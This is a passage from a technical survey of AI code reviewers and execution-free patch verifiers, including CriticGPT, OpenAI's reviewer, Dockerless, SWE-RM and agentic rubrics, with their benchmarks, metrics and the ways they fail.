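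2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own explanation. The ratings, from 1 to 7, cover whether a critique found the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, how concise it is, and how good it is overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
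4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

A recorded bug gives raters something definite to look for. They agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique mentioned the bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated evaluations. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT without training on critiques would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

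The bugs people insert differ from the ones models make, so McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on natural errors. These came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had already marked down for a clear problem.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

On the inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons.

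That 63% is a preference rate between whole critiques, not the share of bugs that CriticGPT found. A person had already noticed each of the natural errors, so the test leaves out errors that people tend to miss, which probably makes it easier for the human reviewers. But those reviewers were a sample of OpenAI's contractors, not the best reviewers available. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the contractors writing fewer comments, followed by their limited knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

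CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. To control this, OpenAI added a search when the critic writes. The search forces the critic to quote another passage, samples several continuations, keeps the best and repeats. From the 28 resulting critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for length. A larger λ produces longer critiques that find more real problems and invent more false ones. Without the search, the trained critic was more cautious, and on natural errors it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each.

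The critic did poorly in the experiment that measured correctness most directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Comments from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to get pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, and the critic could not spot the remaining bugs. It wrote only one critique per solution and did not use the search, so later critics should be able to beat this result easily. Still, the critic's success at finding inserted bugs in everyday code did not carry over to hard algorithmic code, even though it only had to read the code in both tests.

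### People working with a critic

OpenAI also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than unaided people's. At the same level of comprehensiveness, contractors using CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any length setting, so they contributed mostly by filtering its comments.

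In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers contained no code. When CriticGPT named a problem, a second rater read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters judged only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the raters who saw critiques reviewed only answers in which CriticGPT had named a problem. Confident critiques may also have persuaded some raters.

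Later evidence on developers working with language models is less encouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by language models. The developers found more minor issues, but the reviews did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

Yang and colleagues use their own benchmark, CRBugBench, to estimate how many bugs people and agents could catch by reviewing code together. In half of its 1,000 public tasks, people caught the bug in review before merging the change, and in the other half they found it only afterward. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Together with the human reviewers' findings, that would rise to 82.1%, but no person worked with the agent to produce the combined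 figure. It is the average of 100% for the bugs that people had already caught in review and the agent's 64.2% on the others, so it is right only if people would still catch all the same bugs with an agent reviewing alongside them.

### When a comment is worth posting

CriticGPT reviewed short programs for paid raters. OpenAI's later reviewer checks working engineers' pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a repository. Trębacz and colleagues want it to post findings that maximize

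$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The first term is the expected saving if the comment is right. The others are the cost of having a person check it and the expected damage from a false alarm. If every comment is either correct or incorrect, the total is positive when

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

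Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A warning about a bug that would waste ten hours is worth posting if it has at least a 5% chance of being right. For a slip that would waste 15 minutes, the chance must be at least 86%. A comment that could save only five minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes longer. So no single confidence threshold suits every comment. The reviewer's instructions can also change what it reports, from only the most critical and certain problems to as many as possible.

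Checking a comment can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of work that it was right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments also struggled to judge them on code that they did not maintain. Some comments that people label as false alarms are therefore probably correct. If a reviewer can attach a test that fails because of the bug, checking takes less time, and less certain findings become worth posting.

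### Smaller budgets and model-written code

Trębacz and colleagues also measured GPT-5.1-Codex's recall as a reviewer at different token budgets, using issues in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the change, it found a large share of the serious issues. Additional tokens mostly reduced false alarms.

This supports the view that refuting a bad change takes less work than writing a good one. However, the test contains only bugs that a similar model had already found. Bugs that both models tend to miss would not appear in it, so recall on all the bugs in the code is probably lower.

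Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's code, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Codex's remaining bugs may also be harder to find. Either way, a company that shortens reviews to save money loses the most recall on model-written code, which people have the least time to inspect.

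In deployment, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on code written by its own model. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer's comments are less accurate on the agent's code, but authors may also respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

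Neither rate covers the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment, which could be correct or could contain bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said in her talk that some people were already beginning to do so.

### Repository access and execution

In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 reviewed code better when it could both access the repository and run code. With only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes, GPT-5 already found many important problems, but it also raised many false alarms. Adding the two tools together reduced the false alarms, and special training for code review improved the reviewer further. Either tool could explain the reduction, since looking up how the rest of the project calls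 a function could rule out a false alarm just as well as running the function.

To measure whether running code helps models find bugs, a benchmark would need to keep repository access fixed and vary only whether they can run code. Three code-review benchmarks from 2026 address parts of this question, but none makes that comparison. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) varied how much context eight models received for each of 350 pull requests. With only the diff, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. They did worse with more context. For example, they did better with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details about the code's behavior and tests. But Kumar chose the extra text in advance, while an agent with repository access can look for the files it needs. *AACR-Bench* (2026) includes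 such an agent, Claude Code, alongside models that receive either no surrounding code or a fixed selection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of running code either.

CRBugBench gives every agent the repository and a sandbox for running code. Yang and colleagues found that agents used 75% of their turns to read and search, and only 8% to run code. Claude Opus 5 ran code more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of turns against 6.9%), and this sometimes mattered. In one task, Opus 5 installed the development kit and built part of the project to prove that a file was missing from the finished product. The share of turns is a poor measure of how much execution contributes, though, because a single run can settle a question that an agent has spent 20 turns reading about.

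The agents usually opened the right file but often failed to describe the bug, which suggests that running the code could help more at that stage. They opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and described the actual bug in only 56.2%. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described behavior that the code did not have. Running the condition on a suitable input could have exposed the mismatch.

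*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gives a smaller example of a bug that is easy to miss when reading code. A patch checked whether a value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted the integer 1 and the official test failed. A reviewer who thinks of trying 1 can find the bug by running one line in an interpreter.

Researchers have isolated the effect of running code in two tasks related to code review. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared agents that repair bugs with and without permission to run code. Running code did little to help the agents find the right files and made only a small difference to how many bugs they fixed. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) tested a system that reports security vulnerabilities and then tries to confirm each one by running code before repairing it. The system eliminated 61% of false positives, and turning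 off the confirmation step increased unnecessary repairs by 132%. These results fit the idea that running code helps more with ruling out false bugs than with finding real ones. Both tasks differ from code review, however, because a repair agent already knows that a bug exists, and a vulnerability is often easier to demonstrate than a violation of what the author intended. The same comparison is missing for reviewers, and a later section explains how to design it.

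### What accepted comments show about correctness

In OpenAI's own engineering work, code authors change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that they find many of the comments useful, but weaker evidence that the comments are correct, since people can accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one.

In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how closely developers' responses to review comments match experts' judgments. Their benchmark covers about 500,000 pull requests and counts a suggestion as useful if the developer later made a matching change. Experts who couldn't see what the developer did judged 150 comments and considered 60.7% of them to be about real issues. Across 11 review tools, the experts' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the benchmark's automated scores. Developers' actions are therefore a reasonable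 guide to which tools are more precise, but the correlation is uncertain with only 11 tools, and it doesn't show whether a particular comment is right.

Acceptance rates also depend on how people calculate them. The same benchmark gives OpenAI's reviewer a precision of 66.1%, well above OpenAI's own figure of 52.7%. But the benchmark excludes pull requests on which nobody did anything after the review, which made up more than half of the original data. It also averages over pull requests instead of comments. Most of the benchmark's researchers work for Martian, which maintains it, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

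The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study in which comments about readability, bugs and maintainability led to changes significantly more often than comments about design. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by suggesting more small readability improvements, without finding any more bugs. Developers may also accept a harmless but unnecessary edit because making it takes less time than arguing.

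A reviewer's acceptance rate doesn't reflect the bugs it misses. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist to be useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The benchmark counts only one bug per pull request, so some of Gemini's other comments may have described real bugs. Even so, a team that relied on the 78.0% figure would greatly overestimate how well Gemini finds bugs that matter enough for someone to fix later. The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. All four models tested with self-criticism found more bugs after criticizing and revising their own reviews, with gains of 3 to 13 percentage points, without running any code.

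Recall can also mislead if it ignores how many comments a reviewer makes. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of bugs in its first five comments, and Claude Opus 5, five months later, caught 71.9%. But Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, while Opus 4.6 wrote about two. When only the first comment in each review is counted, the share rises from 36% to 42%, so much of the improvement came from additional comments. The benchmark does not measure how many of those comments were wrong, so it can't show whether Opus 5 catches more bugs at the same precision.

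A review can be judged more directly by whether acting on it makes the code correct. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into executable tests. A coding agent revises each pull request using a tool's review, and the review succeeds if the revised code passes those tests. Four tools, including Codex and Claude Code, together solved only about 40% of the tasks.

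Even this method doesn't purely measure bug finding, because success also depends on the suggested repair and the coding agent's skill. In one case, Claude Code noticed that a database field's 200-character limit was too low and suggested raising it. The human reviewer had asked for a field type without that limit, and the test checked for that type by name, so Claude Code's review failed even though it had identified the same fault.

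## Inspecting a repository without running it

Some of the reviewers described so far could open a project's other files, and some could also run them. Opening files requires only a copy of the repository, but running them also requires an environment with the right version of the language, every library the project depends on, sometimes a compiler or a database, and a way to start the tests and interpret their output.

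Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Dockerless* that running a repository's tests requires building a Docker image (a packaged system in which the software runs), sorting out the dependencies, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts that run them and read the results. They add that automated tools for this still succeed on only a limited share of repositories, and that many private or old codebases lack a reproducible environment or adequate tests.

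*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Zeng et al.) proposes a way to verify patches without an execution environment. It doesn't give the cost of building an environment, but it does give the costs of later steps on a benchmark that already had environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tests for an issue at an average cost of $0.50. Running those tests on one candidate patch cost about $0.001, while having a model grade the patch by reading it cost about $0.003. Running the code can therefore be cheaper than reading it once a project has an environment and good tests.

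Without an environment to run the code in, a verifier can still do much of what a programmer does in an unfamiliar codebase. It can search for a function's definition, find the places that call it, read the existing tests, and follow a value from one file to the next.

### A certificate for each verdict

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) at Meta asked an agent to judge, without running the repository's code, whether two patches for the same bug are equivalent. They count two patches as equivalent if every test in the project's suite gives the same result, pass or fail, for both. If one patch is known to pass, an equivalent patch passes too, so the same question can be used to check a candidate patch against a known fix.

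The agent had a command line and up to 100 steps. It could not run the repository's code or tests, because the dependencies weren't installed, and it could not look up the project's history. It could run small standalone Python scripts to check how the language behaves.

In the standard version, the prompt simply asked for an explanation and a yes-or-no answer. In the other version, which Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal reasoning, the agent had to fill in a template, or certificate:

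1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each relevant test, trace the code with the first patch applied and predict whether the test passes. Do the same for the second patch, and compare the results.
3. If the results differ, name a test that shows it and the code path responsible. If they don't, explain why no such test exists.
4. Draw the verdict from the definition of equivalence.

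Two patches for a bug in the web framework Django show what the template can add. The bug affected how Django wrote two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. One patch returned `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and the other returned `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` gives `0476`, whose last two characters are `76`, and the other patch also gives `76`. The agent with the standard prompt concluded that the patches were equivalent.

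With the template, the agent looked for the definition of `format` and found that the same Django file defines its own function of that name. Python checks the current file for a name before it checks the built-ins, so the first patch calls Django's function, which takes a date. The patch passes it the integer 476, and the function raises an error when it tries to read the day of the month, so the patch fails its test.

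A quick test in a standalone script could have reinforced the original mistake, because `format(476, "04d")` would call the built-in function there and return `0476`, matching the wrong answer. The agent couldn't run the code inside the project, so it had to read the right file.

### How accurate the certificates are

Ugare and Chandra first tested the method on 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult. The patches came from different agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, each with the project's own fix and tests. In each non-equivalent pair, the patches looked similar but only one resolved the issue. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, could read the whole repository and the new tests. The template raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and its average number of steps from 10 to 28.

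The template mostly reduced false alarms and did little about missed differences like the one in the Django case. The published percentages imply that the set has about 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. With the standard prompt, the agent wrongly found a difference in about 22 of the equivalent pairs and missed the difference in about 15 of the non-equivalent ones. With the template, these numbers fell to 7 and 12. When the agent compares a candidate patch with a known fix, missing a difference means accepting a wrong patch.

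The other test is closer to practical use. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches written by an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct, and asked models whether each was equivalent to the reference patch, which is the project's own fix. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the model worked with | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and both patches, in a single call | 80.0 | 86.0 |
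| The same, plus the full text of the modified files | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Repository and test code, standard prompt | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Repository and test code, certificate | 91.5 | 93.0 |

A simple measure of text similarity between the two patches reached 73% accuracy, with a cutoff optimized on these same 200 patches. A single call to Opus 4.5, without access to the repository, reached 86%. Letting Opus explore the repository with the standard prompt added only one point, and adding the template added six more, or 12 patches. Evidently, access to files isn't enough if the model doesn't follow the function calls through them. The experiment didn't test the template in a single call without repository access, so it's unclear how much of the six-point gain depends on exploring.

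An accuracy of 93% on an evenly balanced set can also overstate how reliable the verifier would be in use. If it accepted 93% of correct patches and 7% of wrong ones, and only a fifth of candidates were correct, about 77% of the patches it accepted would be correct.

### Where tracing goes wrong

Ugare and Chandra read the remaining errors of Opus 4.5 on the 200 patches and found three main causes. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function does instead of tracing it, despite the template. Sometimes it guessed what a function does from its name because the code belonged to an outside library whose source wasn't available. Sometimes it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would be affected. Running the project's tests would resolve all three, if the tests were available.

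The template helped less reliably on other tasks. In one, the models had to find the faulty lines in a Java project from a failing test's code, without seeing the error message. With the template, Opus 4.5's first five guesses covered every faulty region for 47.8% of 90 bugs, up from 43.3%, but Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how code in real projects behaves, Opus's score rose from 78.3% to 87.0% and Sonnet's stayed at about 84%.

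One of those questions asked whether a check for a missing build directory was necessary. Opus traced five functions, found a real case in which the directory could be empty, and answered that the check was needed. It missed that code further along already handled this case. A long certificate can make a wrong answer like this look well supported, and to catch the error, a reviewer would have to notice that the certificate leaves out a function.

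Nothing outside the model checks whether a certificate's claims are true. A stricter design would have the model propose evidence and use fixed rules to check whether that evidence supports the verdict. Ugare and Chandra describe a similar approach in earlier work by Sistla and colleagues. It translates a model's answer into facts in Datalog, a logic programming language, and checks the reasoning with static analysis, which examines code by fixed rules without running it. The method confirmed judgments about variables used before they have a value, and it caught some cases where the model wrongly judged code equivalent.

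Such rules can check only what they can express. Ugare and Chandra argue that formalizing the behavior of every language and framework in an arbitrary repository is impractical, so they kept their certificates in ordinary language. Rules that encoded how Python looks up names could have caught the Django error, but it is harder to see how rules would cover a library whose source is missing.

### Questions before the verdict

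Dockerless, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Douyin Group, is a model trained for the job instead of a prompt for a general one. It has 9 billion parameters, and it works in stages:

1. It reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. They ask where the fix should take effect, what the code should do, which tests would confirm it, and what else might break.
2. For each question, a separate sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns a short answer with file names and line numbers. The sub-agents work in parallel.
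3. The model reads the issue, both patches, and the answers, and produces a single token: 1 for correct or 0 for wrong.

The score comes from the model's logits, the numbers from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. If ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>0</sub> are the logits for the two verdicts, the score is

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0}+e^{\ell_1}}$$

The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal and 0.88 when ℓ<sub>1</sub> is two units higher. A score is more informative than a binary verdict because it can rank patches that would all receive a 1.

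To train the model, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-5, go through the same stages on patches with known test results, and kept only the runs whose final verdict agreed with the tests. The finished model, Dockerless, can recognize a correct patch that looks unlike the reference. For example, one patch for the plotting library Matplotlib fixed a color bug with an inline condition, while the reference introduced a helper variable. The patch passed its tests, and Dockerless gave it a score of 0.996. DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier model that never opens the repository, gave it 0.035.

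Zeng and colleagues measured AUC on 500 patches for SWE-bench Verified and 276 for Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Dockerless scored 81.0% on the first set and 72.1% on the second, compared with 75.9% and 59.5% for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 was the best general model on the multilingual set, with 63.9%.

Searching the repository probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Dockerless and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had the reference patch but no repository access, and it could answer only 0 or 1. With such answers, many correct and wrong patches tie, and the AUC is the average of the accuracies on correct and on wrong patches. A graded score would probably have raised GPT-5.4's AUC. Dockerless reached 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified without asking any questions, already above GPT-5.4. Four questions raised that to 81.0%, but six gave 79.6% and eight gave 80.3%. With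 500 patches, each of these figures has a standard error of about two points, so the searches may add something, but not much on this evidence.

The design may limit what the searches can add. In the published prompts, neither the question writer nor the sub-agents receive the candidate patch. They collect evidence about the issue and the reference patch, so the evidence would be the same for every candidate, and only the final judge can relate it to the patch under review. If a candidate calls an unusual function elsewhere in the project, no sub-agent has been instructed to read that function.

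### Training a coder on its verdicts

A verifier's scores can also serve as rewards for a model learning to fix bugs. Zeng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model this way and compared the result with training on real test outcomes. The table gives the percentage of issues the model resolved on three benchmarks, as judged by real tests.

| Source of reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
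|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The coder trained with Dockerless scores within 0.4 to 1.3 points of the one trained on real tests. But the training was short, and real tests added only 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 points, which left little room for a difference between reward sources. On SWE-bench Pro, the coder trained with Dockerless ended slightly below where it started. The coders also differed in more than their reward source, because the one trained on real tests could run each project's code while it worked, and the others had only a bare Linux system.

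The preceding step gives better evidence that the scores are informative. Zeng and colleagues trained the base model on 4,000 of 16,000 recorded attempts at fixing issues, all made without project environments. When they used Dockerless to choose the 4,000, the resulting coder resolved 2.4 to 3.4 points more issues than when they chose at random. The coder trained on Dockerless's selection also did about as well as one trained on 4,000 attempts collected with working environments.

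That rough equality doesn't hold for every language. The coder trained with environments resolved 7.0 points more issues in Rust and 13.3 points more in C. Zeng and colleagues suspect the compiler is the cause, because an agent sees its error messages only if it can build the project, but they caution that results from two languages are weak evidence. If they are right, some of the benefit of an environment comes from building the code rather than running tests.

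Dockerless also took longer than running the tests, at about three minutes per patch. This hardly mattered here, because the coder needed 38 minutes on average to write each patch.

### Why a good selector can be a bad teacher

Researchers often evaluate a verifier by having it pick the best of several attempts at each issue. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that this test can be a poor guide to how well a verifier works as the reward for training a coder. They trained two verifiers that did about equally well on the test, raising the share of resolved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points. The coder improved steadily when the first verifier supplied the reward, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

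A verifier can be good at one of three tasks and bad at the others: picking the best attempt at an issue, ranking correct patches above wrong ones across all issues, and giving scores that match the chance of being correct. Suppose a verifier gives a correct patch 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2 on a hard issue, and 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy one. It picks the correct patch both times. But the wrong patch for the easy issue outscores the correct patch for the hard one, so the AUC over both issues is 75%. The scores are also poor probabilities, since a wrong patch got 0.8 and a correct one got 0.3.

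Agreement between scores and actual success rates is called calibration. Shum and colleagues measure it by sorting attempts into ten bins by score and computing the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of attempts, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*, conf is the average score in that bin, and acc is the share of its attempts that are correct. If the attempts in a bin score 0.9 on average and 60% are correct, the bin contributes 0.3 times its share of all attempts. Compared with the other verifier, the one that worked as a reward had an AUC 9.5 points higher and about a third of the calibration error.

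Verifiers with similar AUCs can also differ in how well they choose among attempts. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an earlier verifier from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 77.6%, almost the same as the 78.3% of SWE-RM, the model that Shum and colleagues eventually built. Yet when each picked one of 32 attempts per issue, SWE-RM's picks resolved 62.0% of issues and the earlier verifier's only 51.2%, no better than the coder's usual 51.6%. A single wrong attempt with a very high score can cause a wrong pick among 32 while hardly changing the AUC. Length may also matter, since SWE-RM can read records eight times as long as the earlier verifier could.

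Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward needs both good AUC and good calibration. That is plausible, but the two verifiers differed in both respects and in their training data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the collapse. Their training method compares each attempt with the others on the same issue by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its spread. A verifier that scores every attempt at an issue too low by the same amount therefore does no harm in training, even though its calibration suffers. The order and spacing of scores within each group matter more directly, and neither AUC nor calibration alone measures them.

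The study's best training result came from combining SWE-RM with real tests. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus SWE-RM's score, a finished attempt that failed earned the score alone, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a passing attempt never earned less than a failing one, and the score only affected the ranking of attempts with the same outcome. This reward brought the coder to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. On four other benchmarks, training with SWE-RM alone came within 1.3 points of training with tests alone.

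SWE-RM is "execution-free" in that it runs no code itself, but it can benefit from code the coding agent has already run. It reads the full record of the agent's work, including what the tools returned. If the agent ran a script and got an error, that error is in SWE-RM's input.

### Rubrics without a known fix

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, a paper from Scale AI, withheld that record from its verifier because earlier work had found that an agent's own reasoning can sway the judge. It also withheld the reference patch and the hidden tests.

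An agent first explores the repository and writes a rubric, a checklist for any patch that claims to fix the issue. The items cover whether the edits are confined to what the fix needs, whether they meet the issue's requirements, whether they leave tests and public interfaces intact, and whether the code would behave properly when run. Each item *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* from 1 to 3. A judge that sees only the issue, the patch and the rubric marks each item as met (*s<sub>i</sub>* = 1) or not (*s<sub>i</sub>* = 0), and the patch's score is the weighted share of items met:

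$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The agent writes the rubric inside the benchmark's working environment, with a command line. Only the scoring is strictly free of execution.

With Sonnet 4.5 writing the rubrics and GPT-5 judging, the scores had an AUC of 88.6% on patches by Qwen3-32B. This is higher than Dockerless's 81.0%, even though Dockerless has access to the reference patch. However, Dockerless was tested on different patches. Qwen3-32B resolved only 23% of the issues, so its wrong patches were probably easier to recognize.

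The rubrics also did better than tests that Sonnet 4.5 wrote and ran. The highest-scoring of 16 patches per issue was correct for 40.6% of issues when scored with the rubrics and 33.6% when scored with the tests. Running code evidently doesn't make up for poor tests. Combining rubrics and tests worked better than using either alone. The R2E-Gym project's mixed verifier similarly combines test results with a model's score.

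Reading the repository helped Sonnet 4.5 write moderately better rubrics. When it wrote them from the issue alone, the share of correct picks fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for a stronger coder's. Rubrics written without the repository tend to be vague. One included the criterion that a patch "targets code paths handling relational operators". With access to the repository, Sonnet 4.5 instead named the method and class to change.

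Such precision can also make a rubric too strict. The projects' own fixes, all of which pass the tests, averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, often because a rubric required the change to be in a particular place. To see whether the strictness was useful, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the rubric items failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It judged 54% of these failures substantive, such as a missed root cause, and 46% of little use. GPT-5 had also done the grading, so this is not an independent check.

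In one of the substantive cases, again from Matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset chart crashed when the user asked for tight margins. The candidate patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. The layout then ignored the inset, which could end up in the wrong place in the saved image. The patch still passed the tests because none of them checked for this problem, but the rubric required the fix to preserve the inset's position and size.

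### What each verifier was given

The verifiers in this section all avoid running the project to reach a verdict, but they start from very different information.

| Verifier | Reference patch | New or hidden tests | Repository | Results of running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugare and Chandra, 170 pairs | No, two candidates | Can read them | Yes | Own standalone scripts |
| Ugare and Chandra, 200 patches | Yes | Can read them | Yes | Own standalone scripts |
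| Zeng and colleagues (Dockerless) | Yes | No | Yes, read-only | None |
| Shum and colleagues (SWE-RM) | No | No | Only what the coding agent opened | Whatever the coding agent ran |
| Agentic Rubrics | No | No | While writing the rubric | None while scoring |

The agent at Meta could read test code that supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, so it mainly had to work out what the code would do. Its 93% is therefore strong evidence that a model can trace execution through a real project, but weaker evidence that it can tell what the code should do. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that requiring test code limits where the method applies, and they report no results for the exploring agent without it.

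The reference patch may matter even more, because it contains a working answer. A model given that patch but no repository was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exploring the repository and filling in the certificate raised accuracy to 93%. Neither Ugare and Chandra nor Zeng and colleagues tested the same patches without the reference, so nobody knows how much less accurate their verifiers would be without it.

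These methods need a reference patch, which exists only once somebody has fixed the bug. They can therefore help train a coder on old issues, but they can't be used to review the first fix to a new one. For that, the rubrics better show what reading can achieve. On Qwen3-32B's patches, choosing at random among 16 gave a correct patch for 22.6% of issues, and a perfect choice would have given 51.4%. Choosing with the rubrics gave 40.6%, a little over three fifths of the way from random to perfect, without a known fix, hidden tests or any run of the patched code.

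## Writing tests and deciding what the right output is

In Scale AI's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could run its own tests on each patch, yet it picked fewer correct patches that way than with a checklist. A model that checks a program with its own tests goes through four steps:

1. Read the task and propose inputs that the task allows.
2. State the expected output for each input.
3. Run the program and compare its outputs with the expected ones.
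4. When they differ, decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

Only step 3 needs an interpreter. The interpreter reports the same kind of mismatch whether the test or the program is wrong, so the model has to reread the task to find out which one to fix.

Stating the expected output takes reading and reasoning. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome (a number that reads the same backwards) after a given number. A faulty version works for multiples of 10, so it passes a test with input 120 and expected output 121. Input 123 exposes the bug, but only if the test's writer knows that the correct output is 131.

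A test is valid here if every correct program returns its expected output. Some tasks allow more than one correct output. If a task asks for any shortest route between two points and there are several, a test that accepts only one of them will reject correct programs that return another.

### Ways to get an expected output

The simplest way to decide what the right output is is to predict it from the task description. For a small input, this can be much easier than writing the program. For example, the next palindrome after 123 can be found by trying a few numbers. Predicting the output gets harder for the unusual inputs that are most likely to expose bugs.

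A model can also get the expected output by writing a slow, simple program and running it. Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list of a million. Trying every stretch of the list would take far too long, but it works well on lists of ten numbers, and the code is short enough to get right. The model only has to turn the task into simple code, and the interpreter does the calculation. The model can still misread the task. If all the numbers are negative, the answer depends on whether an empty stretch counts, and a slow program that gets this wrong will give the wrong expected output for every such list.

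Another option is to run several programs on the same input and take the most common output, which works as long as the programs don't share a mistake. If most of them make the same mistake as the earlier median program, the most common output for [1,2,3,4] will be 3.

The last approach checks properties that any right answer must have, rather than exact outputs. For example, negating every number in a list should negate its median. The faulty median program returns 3 for [1,2,3,4] and −2 for [−1,−2,−3,−4], which reveals the bug without anyone working out that the first median should be 2.5. A weaker property, such as having no more than half of the numbers below the median and no more than half above it, would miss the bug because 3 satisfies it.

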